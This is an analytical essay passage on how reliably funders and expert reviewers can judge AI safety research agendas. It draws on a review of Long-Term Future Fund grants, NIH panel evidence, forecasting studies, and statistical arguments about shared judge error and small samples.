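Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, but the figure depends on how one counts. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Leaving out the six grants with very little information raises the rate to 65%. Those six shouldn't all count as failures, because Sempere followed up some of the grants and found that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find.

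Sempere was the only judge and relied mainly on brief internet searches. The review left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Most individual verdicts are private, partly to spare grantees whose risky projects had failed.

The two published examples show how hard it is to define success. One grant paid for Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment. Their average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But according to the review, the grant's success depends mainly on whether the videos lead to more researchers, more donors or some wider change, which remained uncertain. The other grant supported a community centre in Moscow, and its rating is based largely on the organizer's own account. Neither project is research, so the overall success rate doesn't describe safety research alone.

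The review can't show whether the fund's judgments predicted anything, because it has no rejected applications for comparison and no forecasts from the time of the decisions. Without those forecasts, "expected" means what Sempere thought reasonable afterwards. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) reports that the fund chose that round's 21 grantees through independent votes followed by discussion. If the fund kept the votes, a better test could be to check whether the grants with the most support did best.

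Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do much better, which is Sempere's most useful observation for forecasting. This fits the NIH evidence that part of the information in panel scores comes from applicants' records. A funder that relied heavily on track records would struggle to support people new to the field or agendas nobody has worked on before.

### Whether evidence from other fields applies

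There is little direct evidence on how well people can judge AI safety agendas, so we have to rely on evidence from other fields. The task there is much the same, in that a few experts read a short plan and try to predict how it will turn out. Reviewers' scores have been noisy in biomedicine and machine learning, and experts have been too optimistic in psychology, economics and cancer research. Since these problems appear in such different fields, they probably come more from the task than from the subject.

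Safety research overlaps even more directly with machine learning. One pair in Wen and colleagues' forecasting test consisted of two jailbreaking methods, and comparing them is as much a safety question as those in TASTE. Tests of machine-learning ideas are therefore good evidence about the more practical part of safety research.

Reviewers' accuracy in other fields arguably sets a rough upper limit on how well funders can judge speculative safety agendas. NIH panels have decades of experience and judge work that usually produces results within a few years, yet their scores explain about 1% of the variation in citations among the best-scored grants. It would be surprising if safety funders did better with less feedback. They could still exceed this limit, because the NIH figure is lowered by covering only the best-scored grants, and applications in a young field may vary more in quality.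 Safety funders' scores could then correlate more strongly with outcomes even if the funders were no better at judging proposals.

Most of the evidence on predicting scientific impact concerns citations, which are not the goal of safety research. A company might use a method without citing it, and a well-cited result might do more harm than good by giving false reassurance about a dangerous system. These are good reasons not to apply the exact correlations to safety research. They are weaker reasons to expect better predictions there, because experts have also done badly at predicting the results of drug trials, replications of cancer experiments and machine-learning projects, which were not measured in citations.

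More fundamentally, people in the field don't agree on what would count as success. Someone who expects advanced AI to be easy to control may draw different conclusions from an experiment than someone who expects it to be hard. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing faults with public benchmarks, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues by choosing a task with a clear score. That works for individual projects, but it doesn't settle whether the benchmark measures anything that will matter in a more capable system, which is usually what supporters and critics of a speculative agenda disagree about.

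Long delays are an easier problem, and a funder can partly work around them by checking early signs, such as whether an assumption held up or whether other researchers managed to use a method. In other fields, a few years of citations predict later citations fairly well. But early signs are least reliable for novel work, which other researchers are often slow to recognize, so a funder that relied on them could abandon some of the most original agendas too soon.

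There are also too few agendas to learn much from their record. Suppose the field has had ten agendas with 30 projects each, and half of the variation in success lies between agendas because projects in the same agenda share assumptions. For testing a forecast about whole agendas, the 300 projects are then worth only about

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) = 19

independent cases. With 19 cases, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than three times out of four. Comparing projects within an agenda avoids this problem, and there may soon be enough of those to study. It can show which projects are the best way to pursue an agenda, though not whether the agenda is worth pursuing.

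The hardest objection to answer is that the judges may share assumptions, so they could agree with one another and all be wrong. The TASTE judges came from two organizations, MATS and the research centre Constellation. Their instructions gave an Anthropic project as the example of an excellent idea and referred anyone unfamiliar with this kind of research to Anthropic's alignment blog.

Judges may agree with one another because they share the same error. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a project's true merit, an error that all the judges share, and personal noise, with variances of 1, 3 and 4. Any two judges' scores then have a correlation of (1 + 3) / 8, or 0.5, and the average score of a very large number of judges has a correlation of only √(1/4), or 0.5, with true merit. If the judges shared no error and merit had a variance of 4 instead, any two judges' scores would still have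 a correlation of 0.5, but the average would have a correlation of 1 with true merit. We can't tell which case we are in from the scores alone.

Reviewers in every field share assumptions, but assumptions about future AI systems may go untested for years. In medicine, a failed trial eventually provides evidence against a popular theory. Using AI models as judges or researchers wouldn't necessarily add variety. Chen and colleagues found that their agents mostly followed the dominant approach in the literature, with 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy using the same basic technique.

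A funder could bring in judges from outside the field, who are less likely to share its assumptions. But they would also know less about the work. The Novo Nordisk results suggest that reviewers far from a proposal's topic predict its outcome badly, although specialists tend to overrate projects in their own area. Asking both groups would show where they disagree, but the funder couldn't tell which group to believe until some of the projects had outcomes.
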